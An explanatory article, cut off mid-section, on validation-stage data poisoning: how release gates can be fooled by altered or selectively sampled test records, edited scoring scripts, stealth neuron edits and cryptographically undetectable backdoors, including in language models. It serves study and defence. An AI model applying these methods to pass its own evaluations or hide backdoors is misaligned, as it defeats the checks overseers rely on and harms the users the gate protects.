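# Validation-stage data poisoning: how a model can pass its release tests and fail on part of its real users or inputs

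## How a release gate works and where its data can be corrupted

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Before releasing one, developers usually score it on labelled examples that were not used in training. They may then apply a release gate, an automated rule that approves the model if its score reaches a set threshold and blocks it otherwise. Validation-stage data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of these test examples so that the gate makes the wrong decision. A gate can also make the wrong decision without tampering, because a model with a good average score can still perform very badly on one subgroup, meaning a defined part of the inputs such as one region, one type of device or one group of people.

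### Training, validation and test data

In the most common kind of machine learning, each example pairs an input with a label, which is the answer that a person or some other process has given for it. The input might be a photograph with the label "stop sign", or an email with the label "spam". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels. A large model can achieve this partly by memorising the examples, and then its score on them is a poor measure of how well it will handle new inputs. Developers therefore hold some examples back from training.

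Textbooks divide data into three sets, as do the legal definitions in the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Developers use training data to fit the model's learnable parameters. They use validation data to evaluate the trained model and to tune settings that training does not learn, such as how long to train. They use testing data for an independent evaluation, to confirm the expected performance before the system goes on the market.

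In practice, people use these terms more loosely, and many swap "validation" and "test". Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020) use the term "verification data" in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, and Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) use "testset" in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*. Here, "validation set" means any labelled data kept out of training and used to score a model for the release decision. The same data can later serve another purpose. The gating system that Renggli and colleagues built, ease.ml/ci, raises an alarm when a test set has been used too many times to be reliable, and developers can then use the old set to tune new models.

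### From a score to a decision

Release gates come from ordinary software engineering. In continuous integration (CI), developers merge their code into a shared repository at least once a day, and each merge triggers an automatic build and a fixed suite of tests that returns a pass or a fail to the developer. *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (Bernardo, da Costa and colleagues, 2025) explains that in machine learning the tests also cover the data, its format and the model. It cites a 2022 analysis by Rzig and colleagues, which found that only 37% of 4,031 machine-learning projects on GitHub had adopted a CI service. Some of those projects may use CI only to test code, so the share with an automatic gate on model accuracy is probably smaller.

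The simplest gate has one line of arithmetic:

$$\hat a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i], \qquad \text{release } f \text{ if } \hat a \ge a^*.$$

$f$ is the model, $x_i$ is one of the $N$ validation inputs and $y_i$ is its label. The bracketed term is 1 when the model's answer matches the label and 0 otherwise, so $\hat a$ is the fraction the model gets right, and $a^*$ is the threshold. The decision depends on the inputs, the labels, the choice of those $N$ records, the code that computes the sum and the value of $a^*$. Each of these is in a file that someone has permission to edit.

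Release gates used in practice add conditions. A user of ease.ml/ci can write `n > 0.8 +/- 0.05`, where n is the new model's accuracy and 0.05 is the tolerated error in estimating it, and can set a required reliability, such as 0.9999. The user can also require that the new model beat the old one by a margin, or that it change no more than 10% of the old model's predictions. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running machine learning in production, tells teams to compare a new model with the current one before promoting it. Tao and colleagues call verification the last-ditch effort before deployment and hold that a model that misses a criterion should not be released.

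The gate is especially important when the pipeline is automatic. In the more mature set-ups that Google Cloud describes, a schedule, a batch of new data or a drop in live performance can trigger retraining without a human decision. The same automatic run then validates the new model and moves it towards production.

### Where someone can alter the validation data

Someone collects the validation records, labels them, splits them off from the training data and stores them. A script then scores the model on them, and another process promotes the model if the score is high enough.

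Validation data can be corrupted as it is collected. Many teams gather images from the internet, where anyone can post, and then label them with care. Careful labelling removes wrong labels, but Tao and colleagues point out that it leaves faint changes to the pixels, which people hardly notice. An attacker who knows the model can use such changes to make it correctly classify inputs it would otherwise get wrong. Tao and colleagues call these altered inputs hypocritical examples. An attacker may also alter a physical scene. Self-driving cars have to pass a test on designated routes, one of them in Beijing, to get a permit, and Tao and colleagues imagine an attacker disguised as a road cleaner who doctors a stop sign along the way. Carelessness during collection causes cruder flaws. For example, a team that collects data only where it is cheap to do so can end up with almost none from one region.

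Edits to inputs can also lower a score. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) describes small changes to benchmarks, the shared test sets developers use to compare language models. These changes lower one chosen model's score and leave other models' scores intact. If a gate compares a new model with the current one, an attacker could use such edits to lower the current model's score so that a mediocre new model outscores it.

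An attacker can corrupt the test more directly by changing the labels. Suppose a spam filter lets one type of scam through. If someone marks those messages "legitimate" in the validation set, the filter's mistakes count as correct answers. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), a survey from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, advises developers to check their automated labelling routines, the reliability of the employees who label by hand, and random samples of any labels that came from outside. Automated routines can cause the same problem even if everybody is honest. When one faulty routine labels both the training and the validation records, the model learns the routine's errors and scores well for repeating them.

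The split determines which records are used to test the model. An insider who controls it can get a bad model passed without changing any input or label, for example by leaving out night-time photographs or customers from a region where the model does poorly. A more careful insider can use stealthily biased sampling, which selects records that make a bad model look good while the set as a whole still looks representative. Honest mistakes in splitting can also inflate scores. If several scans of one patient are divided between the training and test sets, the model may do well by recognising the patient.

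Anyone with write access to the stored set can do all of these things after the last human review. Berghoff and colleagues recommend cryptographic protection for data in transit and for intermediate results. They also warn that a dataset from a trusted source may have been attacked before it arrived, in which case the protection preserves the corrupted data.

Read access to the test data is a risk even without write access. In the experiments of *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a model's owner knows part of the auditor's test set, 1,000 records in most cases and 500 for a small German credit dataset, and uses it to forge training data. On every dataset, the attack kept accuracy high on the audit records while lowering it on a separate evaluation set that stood in for the real world. The audit file never changed, so an integrity check on it would not have detected the attack.

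Renggli and colleagues address the same weakness by distinguishing the team that supplies the test set from the team that builds the models, though they concede that the two can be the same in practice. Their system can also email the test result to a third party and withhold it from the developer. A developer who sees even a series of pass/fail results can learn something about the hidden records and adapt the next model to it.

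The scoring script can produce a false pass even when the test data is intact. For example, a model that makes 660 errors on 10,000 items has an accuracy of 93.4% and should fail a gate set at 94%. If an insider edits the script to skip one failure in ten, it counts 594 errors on 9,934 items, or 94.02% accuracy, and the model ships. A script that silently drops any input that crashes the model can have a similar effect, perhaps without its author realizing it. Neither case is data poisoning in the strict sense, since the records are unchanged, but the person reading the result cannot distinguish it from poisoning.

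Promotion is the last step where someone can interfere. Someone with the right permissions can lower $a^*$, override a fail, or swap the model file after scoring, so that the recorded score belongs to a different model. Google Cloud recommends logging the pipeline version, who ran it and the metrics for each run, which at least gives an investigator records to compare. It also describes using a canary deployment or an A/B test, in which the new model serves part of the live traffic before it serves all of it. This further check does not use the stored validation set.

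### Why a split of a poisoned pool is poisoned too

Many validation sets are drawn from the same pool as the training data. The AI Act's definition, in the European Commission's text, allows a validation set to be "a separate data set or part of the training data set". If an attacker has already poisoned the pool, a random split puts a proportional share of the poisoned data in the validation set.

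If an attacker mislabels 500 records, all of one kind, in a pool of 50,000, and a random fifth of the pool becomes the validation set, about 100 of the 10,000 validation records will carry the attacker's label. About 400 will remain in the training data. A model that learns the attacker's rule from those 400 will match the labels on the 100, while a sound model will be marked wrong on all 100 because it gives the true answers. If the two models do equally well on everything else, the corrupted one will score about one percentage point higher, and a gate that chooses the higher-scoring model will choose it.

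*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) deliberately creates this situation using backdoors, planted behaviours that appear only when an input contains the attacker's trigger. Most of its data (76%) represents a public dataset that an adversary has tampered with, and another 19% represents a smaller, clean dataset that the developer curated in-house. The experimenters split each part 80/20 into training and validation sets, train a first model on the tampered part until validation accuracy stops improving, and then fine-tune it on the clean part. Because they know which data is poisoned, they can track accuracy on the clean and poisoned validation sets separately throughout. A developer who had downloaded the public dataset and split it would have only the poisoned validation set.

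How much the inheritance matters depends on the attack. Some poisoning aims to ruin a model's overall accuracy, and Berghoff and colleagues note that testing can detect the resulting drop. Tao and colleagues call this a standard criticism of such attacks, but reply that it no longer applies when the verification data are also under attack.

### A clean validation set and a failing subgroup

Berghoff and colleagues also consider an attacker who degrades a traffic-sign model only on stop signs. The damage affects a small fraction of the test set and is harder to detect, so they advise choosing the metrics carefully. Performance can also be uneven without an attacker. In an example from Google Cloud, a new version of a model that predicts which customers will leave may be more accurate overall than the last one, while its accuracy varies widely between customer regions.

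A validation set has 10,000 items, 200 of them in a subgroup G, and the gate requires 94% accuracy overall. The model is right on 95.5% of the items outside G and 40% of those inside it.

| Items | Number | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside G | 9,800 | 9,359 | 95.5% |
| In G | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,439 | 94.4% |

The model clears the gate by 39 items and ships. If the validation set mirrors real use, people in G will get a wrong answer three times in five. G accounts for only 2% of the items but 120 of the 561 errors, about a fifth. The gate checks only the total number of errors and doesn't report G's separately.

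The model would still pass if its accuracy in G were lower. The gate requires 9,400 correct answers and the model gets 9,359 outside G, so it needs only 41 of the 200 in G, an accuracy of 20.5%. If its accuracy outside G were 96%, it would get 9,408 correct there and pass even if it failed on every item in G.

Every record in this example is genuine and every label is correct, so a line-by-line audit of the file would find no errors. A second uncorrupted validation set with the same mix of people would give roughly the same 94.4%. The fault is in the acceptance rule, which sets one threshold for everybody.

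### An altered validation set

Tampering with the validation data makes the score false, though the threshold may be sensible. It can take few changes. A model that truly gets 9,300 of 10,000 items right misses a 94% gate by 100 items, so an attacker has to make 100 wrong answers, 1% of the file, count as right by relabelling the items, perturbing them or replacing them with easier ones. In this case a second validation set could help, provided that the attacker had not reached it too, because the model would score about 93% on it instead of 94%.

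This kind of attack has no settled name. "Validation-stage poisoning" describes it well enough, but most definitions of data poisoning refer to training data. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines a data poisoning attack as one in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. It observes that research mostly considers attacks at the training or deployment stage, and the validation between them gets little attention. NIST also lists "testing data control" among an attacker's capabilities, but uses the term to mean altering the inputs to a model already in use. Berghoff and colleagues also define poisoning in terms of the training set. Tao and colleagues describe an attack that targets the data behind a release decision, but they call it a hypocritical attack and treat data poisoning as a threat to the learning stage.

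Newer work has added terms without closing the gap. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) distinguish attackers who control the training data, the test data or both, and coin "adversarial benchmark" for a benchmark built or modified to serve an attack. But they focus on planting backdoors and exclude cases where the developer uses the attacker's data only for evaluation, because then no poison reaches the model. In their scenarios where only the test set is poisoned, the developer trains on the test examples or on new examples derived from them, and that training causes the harm.

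## What a validation score can and cannot show, in theory

### How little a rare subgroup moves the average

A model's overall accuracy is an average over its subgroups, weighted by their size. Let $w$ be the share of the validation set that belongs to a subgroup $G$, $a_G$ the model's accuracy in $G$, and $a_R$ its accuracy on the rest. Then

$$a = (1-w)\,a_R + w\,a_G = a_R - w\,d, \qquad \text{where } d = a_R - a_G.$$

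The extra error $d$ in the subgroup lowers the overall score by $w \cdot d$. In the 10,000-item example, $w$ is 0.02 and $d$ is 0.955 − 0.40 = 0.555, so the failure in G lowers the score by 1.1 percentage points, from 95.5% to 94.4%.

Chance also moves the score. If the developer drew another 10,000 records from the same source, the result would differ slightly. For a model with this accuracy, the 95% sampling margin is

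$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.944 \times 0.056}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0045,$$

or about 0.45 points either way. The 1.1-point loss is larger than that, but a developer would recognise it as a loss only by knowing that the model should have scored 95.5%. If the subgroup had fewer than about 80 items and the same extra error, the loss would be smaller than the sampling margin, and even a developer who knew the right figure could put it down to chance.

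A release test that compares the new model with the current one can also miss a failure in G. If the new model is half a percentage point more accurate outside G, it gains 49 right answers there. It can then lose 49 in G and still match the current model's overall score, even though its accuracy in G falls by 24.5 points. A rule that at most 10% of predictions may change can miss the failure too, because it allows 1,000 changes among the 10,000 validation items and G has only 200 items.

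Very rare inputs may be missing from the validation set. If a subgroup makes up a share $w$ of the population, the probability that a random sample of $n$ records contains nobody from it is $(1-w)^n$. For a subgroup of one in 10,000 and a sample of 10,000, that probability is about 37%.

### How much a few altered records can change

The arithmetic of averages also limits what an attacker can gain by tampering. Each record contributes either 0 or $1/n$ to the measured accuracy, so altering one record moves the score by at most $1/n$. Someone who can alter $k$ of the $n$ records can therefore raise the overall score, and the score in a subgroup of $m$ records, by at most

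$$\Delta a \le \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \Delta a_G \le \frac{k}{m}.$$

In the example, an attacker who turns 100 of G's 120 errors into correct answers raises G's score from 40% (80 items correct) to 90% (180 items correct). The overall score rises from 94.4% to 95.4%.

An attacker needs some knowledge of the model to reach the bound, because altering a record the model already gets right does not raise the score. If the attacker picked 100 of G's items at random and made them all count as correct, about 60 of them would be errors, and the score on G would rise to about 70%. Deleting records is also less effective than altering them. If the attacker removed 100 of G's errors, the model would get 80 of the remaining 100 items right, a score of 80%. Experiments are needed to measure how often an attacker can turn an error into a right answer with an imperceptible change to the input. Tao and colleagues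 call the measured rate hypocritical risk.

The number of records an attacker must alter to falsify a subgroup's score depends on $m$, however large the whole set is. Raising the measured accuracy by 50 points takes 100 altered records in G but only 10 in a subgroup of 20. Those 10 would move the overall score by a tenth of a point, well inside the sampling margin. Even in G, an attacker could add 22.5 points with 45 altered records and move the overall score by only 0.45 points. Small subgroups need the fewest altered records, and a developer who watches only the overall score is unlikely to notice the change. Gates that set a threshold for each subgroup expose failures that the average hides, but they rely on scores from few records, which are easier to falsify and imprecise even without tampering.

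The bounds apply only to changes in the records. They don't restrain someone who can edit the scoring script or the threshold.

### Why a reused validation set wears out

A validation set can become misleading even if nobody alters it or intends any harm. The score is a fair estimate of real performance when the developer has built the model without learning anything about the validation records. But developers usually test a model, keep the changes that helped, and test again on the same records. Some of those changes help only on those records, so the score drifts above the model's true accuracy. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting.

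A holdout set is no longer an independent test once it has been used to choose a model's attributes. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets and combined 500 of them into a simple classifier. Over 100 runs, the classifier averaged above 63% on the holdout set.

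A larger test set can compensate for reuse. Renggli and colleagues calculate the size that ease.ml/ci needs from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average is likely to stray from its true value:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error in the accuracy and $\delta$ is the tolerated probability of exceeding it. To test $H$ models without showing the developer any results, the system replaces $\delta$ with $\delta/H$. If the developer sees each pass or fail, it uses $\delta/2^H$. After 32 results there are $2^{32}$ possible histories of passes and fails, each of which could lead the developer to a different next model, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them. With a required reliability of 0.9999, the formula gives these sizes:

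| Use of the test set | Labels for ±1 point | Labels for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 46,052 | 1,843 |
| 32 models, results withheld | 63,381 | 2,536 |
| 32 models, every result shown | 156,956 | 6,279 |

Although the number of histories is enormous, the formula uses only its logarithm, so each result shown to the developer adds only about 3,500 labels at ±1 point. Collecting a fresh test set for each of the 32 models would take about two million labels. For a 10,000-item set, the same formula gives an error of ±2.1 points for one model and ±4.0 points for 32 models with every result shown. These errors are much wider than the 0.45-point margin because they are calculated for 99.99% reliability instead of 95%, and because Hoeffding's inequality assumes nothing about the model's accuracy. At that standard, the 1.1-point drop caused by G is within the margin of error.

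Showing that a new model beats an old one takes still more labels, because the system has to estimate two accuracies. At ±1 point and the same reliability, 32 comparisons need 267,385 labels with results withheld and 641,684 with results shown. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels practical for many users, since two to four engineers can produce that many in a day at two seconds each. Successive models are usually similar, which lets them reduce the requirement. If the old and new models disagree on at most 10% of items, 29,000 samples are enough with results withheld and 67,000 with results shown. Only the disagreements need labels, which reduces the daily work to 2,188 labels for each new model. The system can also show results but retire the test set as soon as a model passes. Until then the developer has seen only fails, so there is one possible history at each step,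 and the test set can be the same size as with results withheld.

Dwork and colleagues instead limit what the developer learns about the holdout set, which the developer can use only through their algorithm, Thresholdout. For each model, Thresholdout compares the accuracy on the training data with the accuracy on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, which reveals little about the holdout except that the two are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering. The number of models it can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that few of them overfit. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%, though with looser settings than the proof requires. The developer could still find a good classifier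 when 20 of the attributes had a real connection to the label.

The proof uses the same $1/n$ as the tampering bound. One record affects an average so little that a small amount of noise hides its contribution. The noise keeps a developer from learning too much about the holdout, but it doesn't correct records that an attacker has altered. If $k$ records were altered, the average that Thresholdout protects is already wrong by up to $k/n$.

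Reuse has often done less damage in practice than these worst-case calculations allow. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, a 2026 paper on AI research agents, cites work by Recht and colleagues, who built new test sets for established benchmarks. Accuracy fell on the new sets, but models that had improved on the old ones had mostly improved on the new ones too, which suggests that adaptive overfitting was not the main cause of the fall. One likely reason for the limited damage, given in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), is that models trained for the same benchmark make very similar predictions, which leaves less chance variation to exploit. Automated searches over a model's settings can still overfit a validation set substantially, according to the same paper.

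This reassurance comes mostly from tests that report a single score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that the test-set size needed for safe reuse grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions when the number of criteria is fixed, but can grow with the square root of the number of submissions when the number of criteria also grows, even logarithmically. The theorem concerns leaderboards that track the best result under every weighting of the criteria, so it doesn't apply directly to a gate that returns a single pass or fail. But a gate that reports a separate score for each of many subgroups gives the developer more to adapt to, and experience with single-score benchmarks is weak evidence that such a gate will stay reliable under repeated use.

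Automated developers make the question more pressing because they can try many versions quickly. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes a method for AI agents that revise themselves and test each revision on the same benchmark. The method returns only whether each revision is accepted, and it divides the allowed probability of error among all possible decision histories, much as ease.ml/ci does.

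### Edits to the model that a secret validation set misses

*The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (Tyukin, Higham and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who, unlike those discussed so far, has no access to the test data. The model's owner keeps a secret list of inputs and the original model's outputs for them, and checks that the model still reproduces those outputs. The attacker, perhaps a disgruntled member of the development team, can edit the model but can't see the list. A stealth attack succeeds if the edited model gives the expected output on every secret input, within a tiny tolerance, and the attacker's chosen output on one trigger input. The attack involves no data poisoning or retraining.

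Before a neural network makes a decision, it turns the input into a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. The attacker chooses a random direction in that space and searches for an input, called the trigger, whose point lies close to a chosen spot in that direction. The attacker then adds one artificial neuron that outputs zero unless a point lies far enough out in the same direction. The neuron has no effect on most common inputs, but it changes the decision for the trigger.

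The theorem has three main assumptions. The attacker knows an upper limit $M$ on the number of secret inputs, knows the radius of some ball that contains all their points, and can find an input that lands close enough to the chosen spot. If the input lands exactly on it, the probability of success is at least

$$1 - M\,\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\pi}}\,\frac{\Gamma(q/2)}{\Gamma(q/2+1/2)}\,\frac{(1-c^2)^{(q-1)/2}}{c},$$

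where $q$ is the number of dimensions, $\Gamma$ is the gamma function (an extension of the factorial), and $c$ is a setting between 0 and 1 that the attacker chooses. The subtracted term is a limit on the probability that one secret input sets off the neuron, multiplied by the number of inputs. A larger secret set therefore helps the owner only in proportion to its size, whereas extra dimensions help the attacker exponentially. With $c$ close enough to 1, the attacker's chance of success approaches certainty for any fixed number of dimensions.

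The attack's guaranteed success rate depends heavily on how precisely the attacker places the trigger. For 2,500 secret inputs, 200 dimensions and a $c$ of 0.3, Tyukin and colleagues calculate a guaranteed success rate of 95.6% when the trigger misses its spot by 1% of the spot's distance from the centre. The guarantee falls to 10.5% for a miss of 5%, and at 10% the formula guarantees nothing. By the same formula, an owner who enlarged the secret set to 10,000 inputs would lower the 95.6% only to about 82%. A further theorem, which also assumes that the secret inputs are not too tightly clustered, guarantees 88.6% for 2,500 inputs even when the miss is 10%.

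Experiments on small image classifiers show that the attack is feasible but does not always succeed. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, 13 of 20 attacks left the added neuron silent on all 1,000 secret images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, all 20 attacks succeeded when the attacker added a neuron, and 17 of 20 succeeded when the attacker replaced an existing one to keep the network's original structure. Replacement is possible because large networks contain redundant parts. The attacked layer of the CIFAR-10 network had 128 neurons, and removing any one of 85 of them changed no answers on the secret set. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, extended the idea to language models, where a small change to the weights can set the response to a single prompt chosen by the attacker.

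The theorem concerns one trigger that the attacker has chosen independently of the secret set, so it doesn't show that an attacker can hide a failure across a whole subgroup. If an edit changed the answers for 2% of ordinary users, a representative set of 10,000 would contain about 200 of them, and comparing outputs would show the change.

The theorem also doesn't rule out inspecting the model itself. Tyukin and colleagues recommend computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the model's contents change, and checking it while the model is in use. This detects an attacker's edit only if the owner recorded the hash beforehand. They also suggest removing redundant neurons, using narrower layers to reduce the number of dimensions, and making precise triggers harder to find.

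### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An attacker who trains the model doesn't need to edit it afterwards, and there may be no clean version to compare it with. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on its own held-out data, which may be clean. But the company has planted a backdoor and can sell customers the secret of using it. A customer can then turn a rejection into an approval by changing a few of the least significant digits in the requested amount.

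One of their constructions works with any classifier and uses digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. The company adds a signature checker that runs alongside the original classifier and treats part of each input as a possible signature. The checker overrides the classifier's answer only if the signature is valid. Anyone can run the check, but only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature in a reasonable time.

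The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. If it holds, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. The backdoored model therefore has practically the same accuracy as the original on any test the bank can devise, even if the bank collects more validation records or keeps them secret. Seeing customers' altered applications doesn't help the bank forge a new one.

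This guarantee covers only the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature checker from someone who reads the model's code, so inspection may reveal it. They prove a stronger guarantee for certain simple networks, where no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor even with the full weights and training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the network's first layer. Detecting the change would require solving problems that cryptographers believe to be intractable, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices.

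The stronger result covers only networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and never trained. Developers usually train those weights. The backdoor is also easy to copy, because the secret is a fixed change that works on every input, and anyone who sees one altered input next to its original can work it out. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that in one of the 2022 constructions, an outsider without the key can efficiently create adversarial inputs at least as strong as those the key provides. The paper's own construction extends to deep networks and gives the key holder a provable advantage. It requires a random first layer that training leaves fixed, later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and inputs made of whole numbers in a limited range. The backdoor lets the key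 holder find inputs that are far apart but receive almost the same output, which is different from flipping a loan decision.

A hidden backdoor also differs from a failure on ordinary customers, because it must respond only to inputs that almost never occur naturally. Otherwise, random testing would detect it. A separate impossibility result covers some attacks that poison training data to make a model fail on a subgroup of ordinary inputs.

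The bank still has options, but each has drawbacks. It can require a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed training algorithm. The proof must also cover the random numbers, for example by having the bank supply them. Producing it takes much more computation than training alone. This approach suits a company that only rents out computing power, but it is much harder to apply when the bank is paying for expertise and can't specify the algorithm itself. The bank can also train the model further on clean data, but this may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent, the standard training method, no longer changes it.

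The bank can also try to make the backdoor harmless without finding it. It can add random noise to several copies of each application and average the classifier's answers, so that a tiny change to the input no longer decides the result. This works if the noise is larger than the attacker's change and the correct answers vary smoothly between similar applications. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor triggered by a larger change, and the noise needed to defeat it may make the classifier useless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents other methods that provably weaken or remove some backdoors using only the model's answers. These also require the true labels to have a suitable mathematical structure, which the bank would have to establish for its own loan data.

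## Experiments that alter validation data so that a bad model passes

The $k/n$ bound limits how far an attacker can raise a score by altering $k$ records, but it doesn't show how often an attacker can turn an error into a right answer, or whether a reviewer would notice. Researchers have run experiments on both questions by changing the pixels of validation images and by choosing which genuine records go into a validation set. Others have put poisoned examples into the small trusted sets that some defences depend on.

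### Altering the inputs

Tao and colleagues define a hypocritical example by reversing the definition of an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Suppose a model $f$ misclassifies an input $x$ whose true label is $y$. A hypocritical example is an altered input $x'$ such that

$$f(x')=y \quad\text{and}\quad \|x'-x\|\le\epsilon.$$

The label stays correct, and the picture still shows the same thing. In the main experiments $\epsilon$ is 8/255, so the attacker can change each colour value in a pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. To find $x'$, the attacker calculates how each pixel affects the model's confidence in the true label and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises that confidence. The attacker then reduces any change larger than $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$ and repeats the process.

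For most tests, Tao and colleagues used the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images as the clean validation set. They trained some models properly and deliberately produced others that were unfit for release. The last row of the table is for Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes.

| Model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained normally | 94.4% | 100% |
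| ResNet-18, trained on random labels | 9.8% | 100% |
| Simple fully connected network, trained normally | 58.1% | 99.3% |
| Simple fully connected network, untrained | 8.6% | 99.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10, untrained | 10.1% | 40.6% |
| ResNet-18, trained normally on Tiny-ImageNet | 64.0% | 100% |

After training on random labels, about 90% of them wrong, the standard image classifier ResNet-18 did no better than guessing among the ten classes on the original images, yet it classified every altered image correctly. A simple network that had learned nothing scored 99.6% on the altered images. If a buyer required 99.9% accuracy, Tao and colleagues' illustrative figure, both ResNet-18 models in the first two rows would fail on the original images and pass on the altered ones.

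An attacker would rarely need to alter the whole set. The normally trained ResNet-18 makes 562 errors on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a release test that requires 99.9% accuracy allows 10, so altering 552 images is enough.

Hypocritical risk is the fraction of inputs that the model gets right after the best alteration the attacker can make. It includes inputs that the model already gets right, since those need no change. Theorem 4.4 in the paper separates the two groups:

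$$R_{\text{hyp}}(f,\mathcal D)=1-\bigl(1-R_{\text{hyp}}(f,\mathcal D^-)\bigr)\,R_{\text{nat}}(f,\mathcal D).$$

Here $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the model's ordinary error rate, $\mathcal D$ is the whole data distribution, and $\mathcal D^-$ is the part that the model gets wrong. The product on the right is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong and the attacker can't fix. The risk over $\mathcal D$ can be high just because the model is accurate. A model with 99% accuracy would have a hypocritical risk of 99% over $\mathcal D$ even if an attacker could hide none of its errors. Tao and colleagues therefore prefer the risk over $\mathcal D^-$, which is the proportion of the model's errors that an attacker can hide.

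They then tried to train models that resist the attack. The usual defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on images altered to make it fail. This teaches the model to keep its right answers when someone alters the input, but it doesn't directly stop an attacker from correcting the wrong ones. TRADES, a related method, penalises changes in the model's output when the image changes slightly, whichever way the answer moves. Tao and colleagues' own method, THRM, penalises changes in the output under hypocritical alterations in particular. In both methods a setting $\lambda$ fixes the weight of the penalty. The results on CIFAR-10 were as follows:

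| Training method | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on altered images | Share of errors hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 84.1% | 96.9% | 81% |
| TRADES, $\lambda=6$ | 81.1% | 95.2% | 75% |
| THRM, $\lambda=40$ | 81.2% | 94.2% | 69% |
| THRM, $\lambda=100$ | 73.7% | 85.9% | 46% |
| TRADES, $\lambda=100$ | 65.8% | 79.3% | 39% |

Every method reduces the share of errors that the attacker can hide, but also lowers accuracy. With THRM at $\lambda=40$, the attacker can still get a model with 81% real accuracy past a 94% gate. At $\lambda=100$ neither model can reach 94%, but each has lost more than 20 points of real accuracy. Tao and colleagues also tested a network architecture that limits how quickly its output can change as its input changes. A mathematical proof shows that nearly half of its errors cannot be hidden by any alteration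 of the allowed size, but in practice attacks hid a larger share of its errors than with TRADES or THRM.

These defences help least when a model has only narrowly missed the threshold. If a model makes 700 errors on 10,000 images, an attacker must hide 100 of them to raise its measured accuracy from 93% to 94%, and one who can hide 39% of the errors has about 270 to choose from. The defences also depend on the team that trains the model. That team would have to give up accuracy to protect a test that somebody else may run, and a careless or dishonest team has little reason to do so.

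The experiment's main limitation is that the attacker has full access to the finished model. Tao and colleagues made new alterations for each model after training it, and they left open whether alterations made for one model also help another. An insider who can read the model file and edit the validation set just before scoring could carry out this attack. Someone who posts images online before the model exists would have to rely on alterations transferring between models, as would the imagined road cleaner with the stop sign, unless the car's model has leaked. The road cleaner would also have to reproduce with paint what the experiment did to digital pixels. If the developer fixes the validation set before training and can show that it hasn't changed since, the insider has to rely on transfer too.

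These experiments tested only the accuracy of image classifiers. Tao and colleagues suggest that similar alterations might get a bad model past a fairness or robustness test, but they did not try it. The attack on language models in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* lowers a score, so it wouldn't help a bad model reach a fixed threshold. Language-model tests also often use a second model to grade the answers. Someone who tampered with that grader could falsify the score without changing the validation data, and experiments on image classifiers don't show how easy that would be.

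### Choosing which records to include

A reviewer who kept the original images could find altered pixels by comparing the files, but this check doesn't work when someone biases a dataset by selecting which records to include, because each record is unchanged. In *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019) studied a company that publishes a sample of its decisions as evidence that it treats two groups alike. They measured fairness by demographic parity, the difference between the groups' rates of positive decisions, so the experiments concern decision rates and not accuracy. A detector, such as a regulator or a journalist, uses some independent records from the same population to check whether the published sample looks representative.

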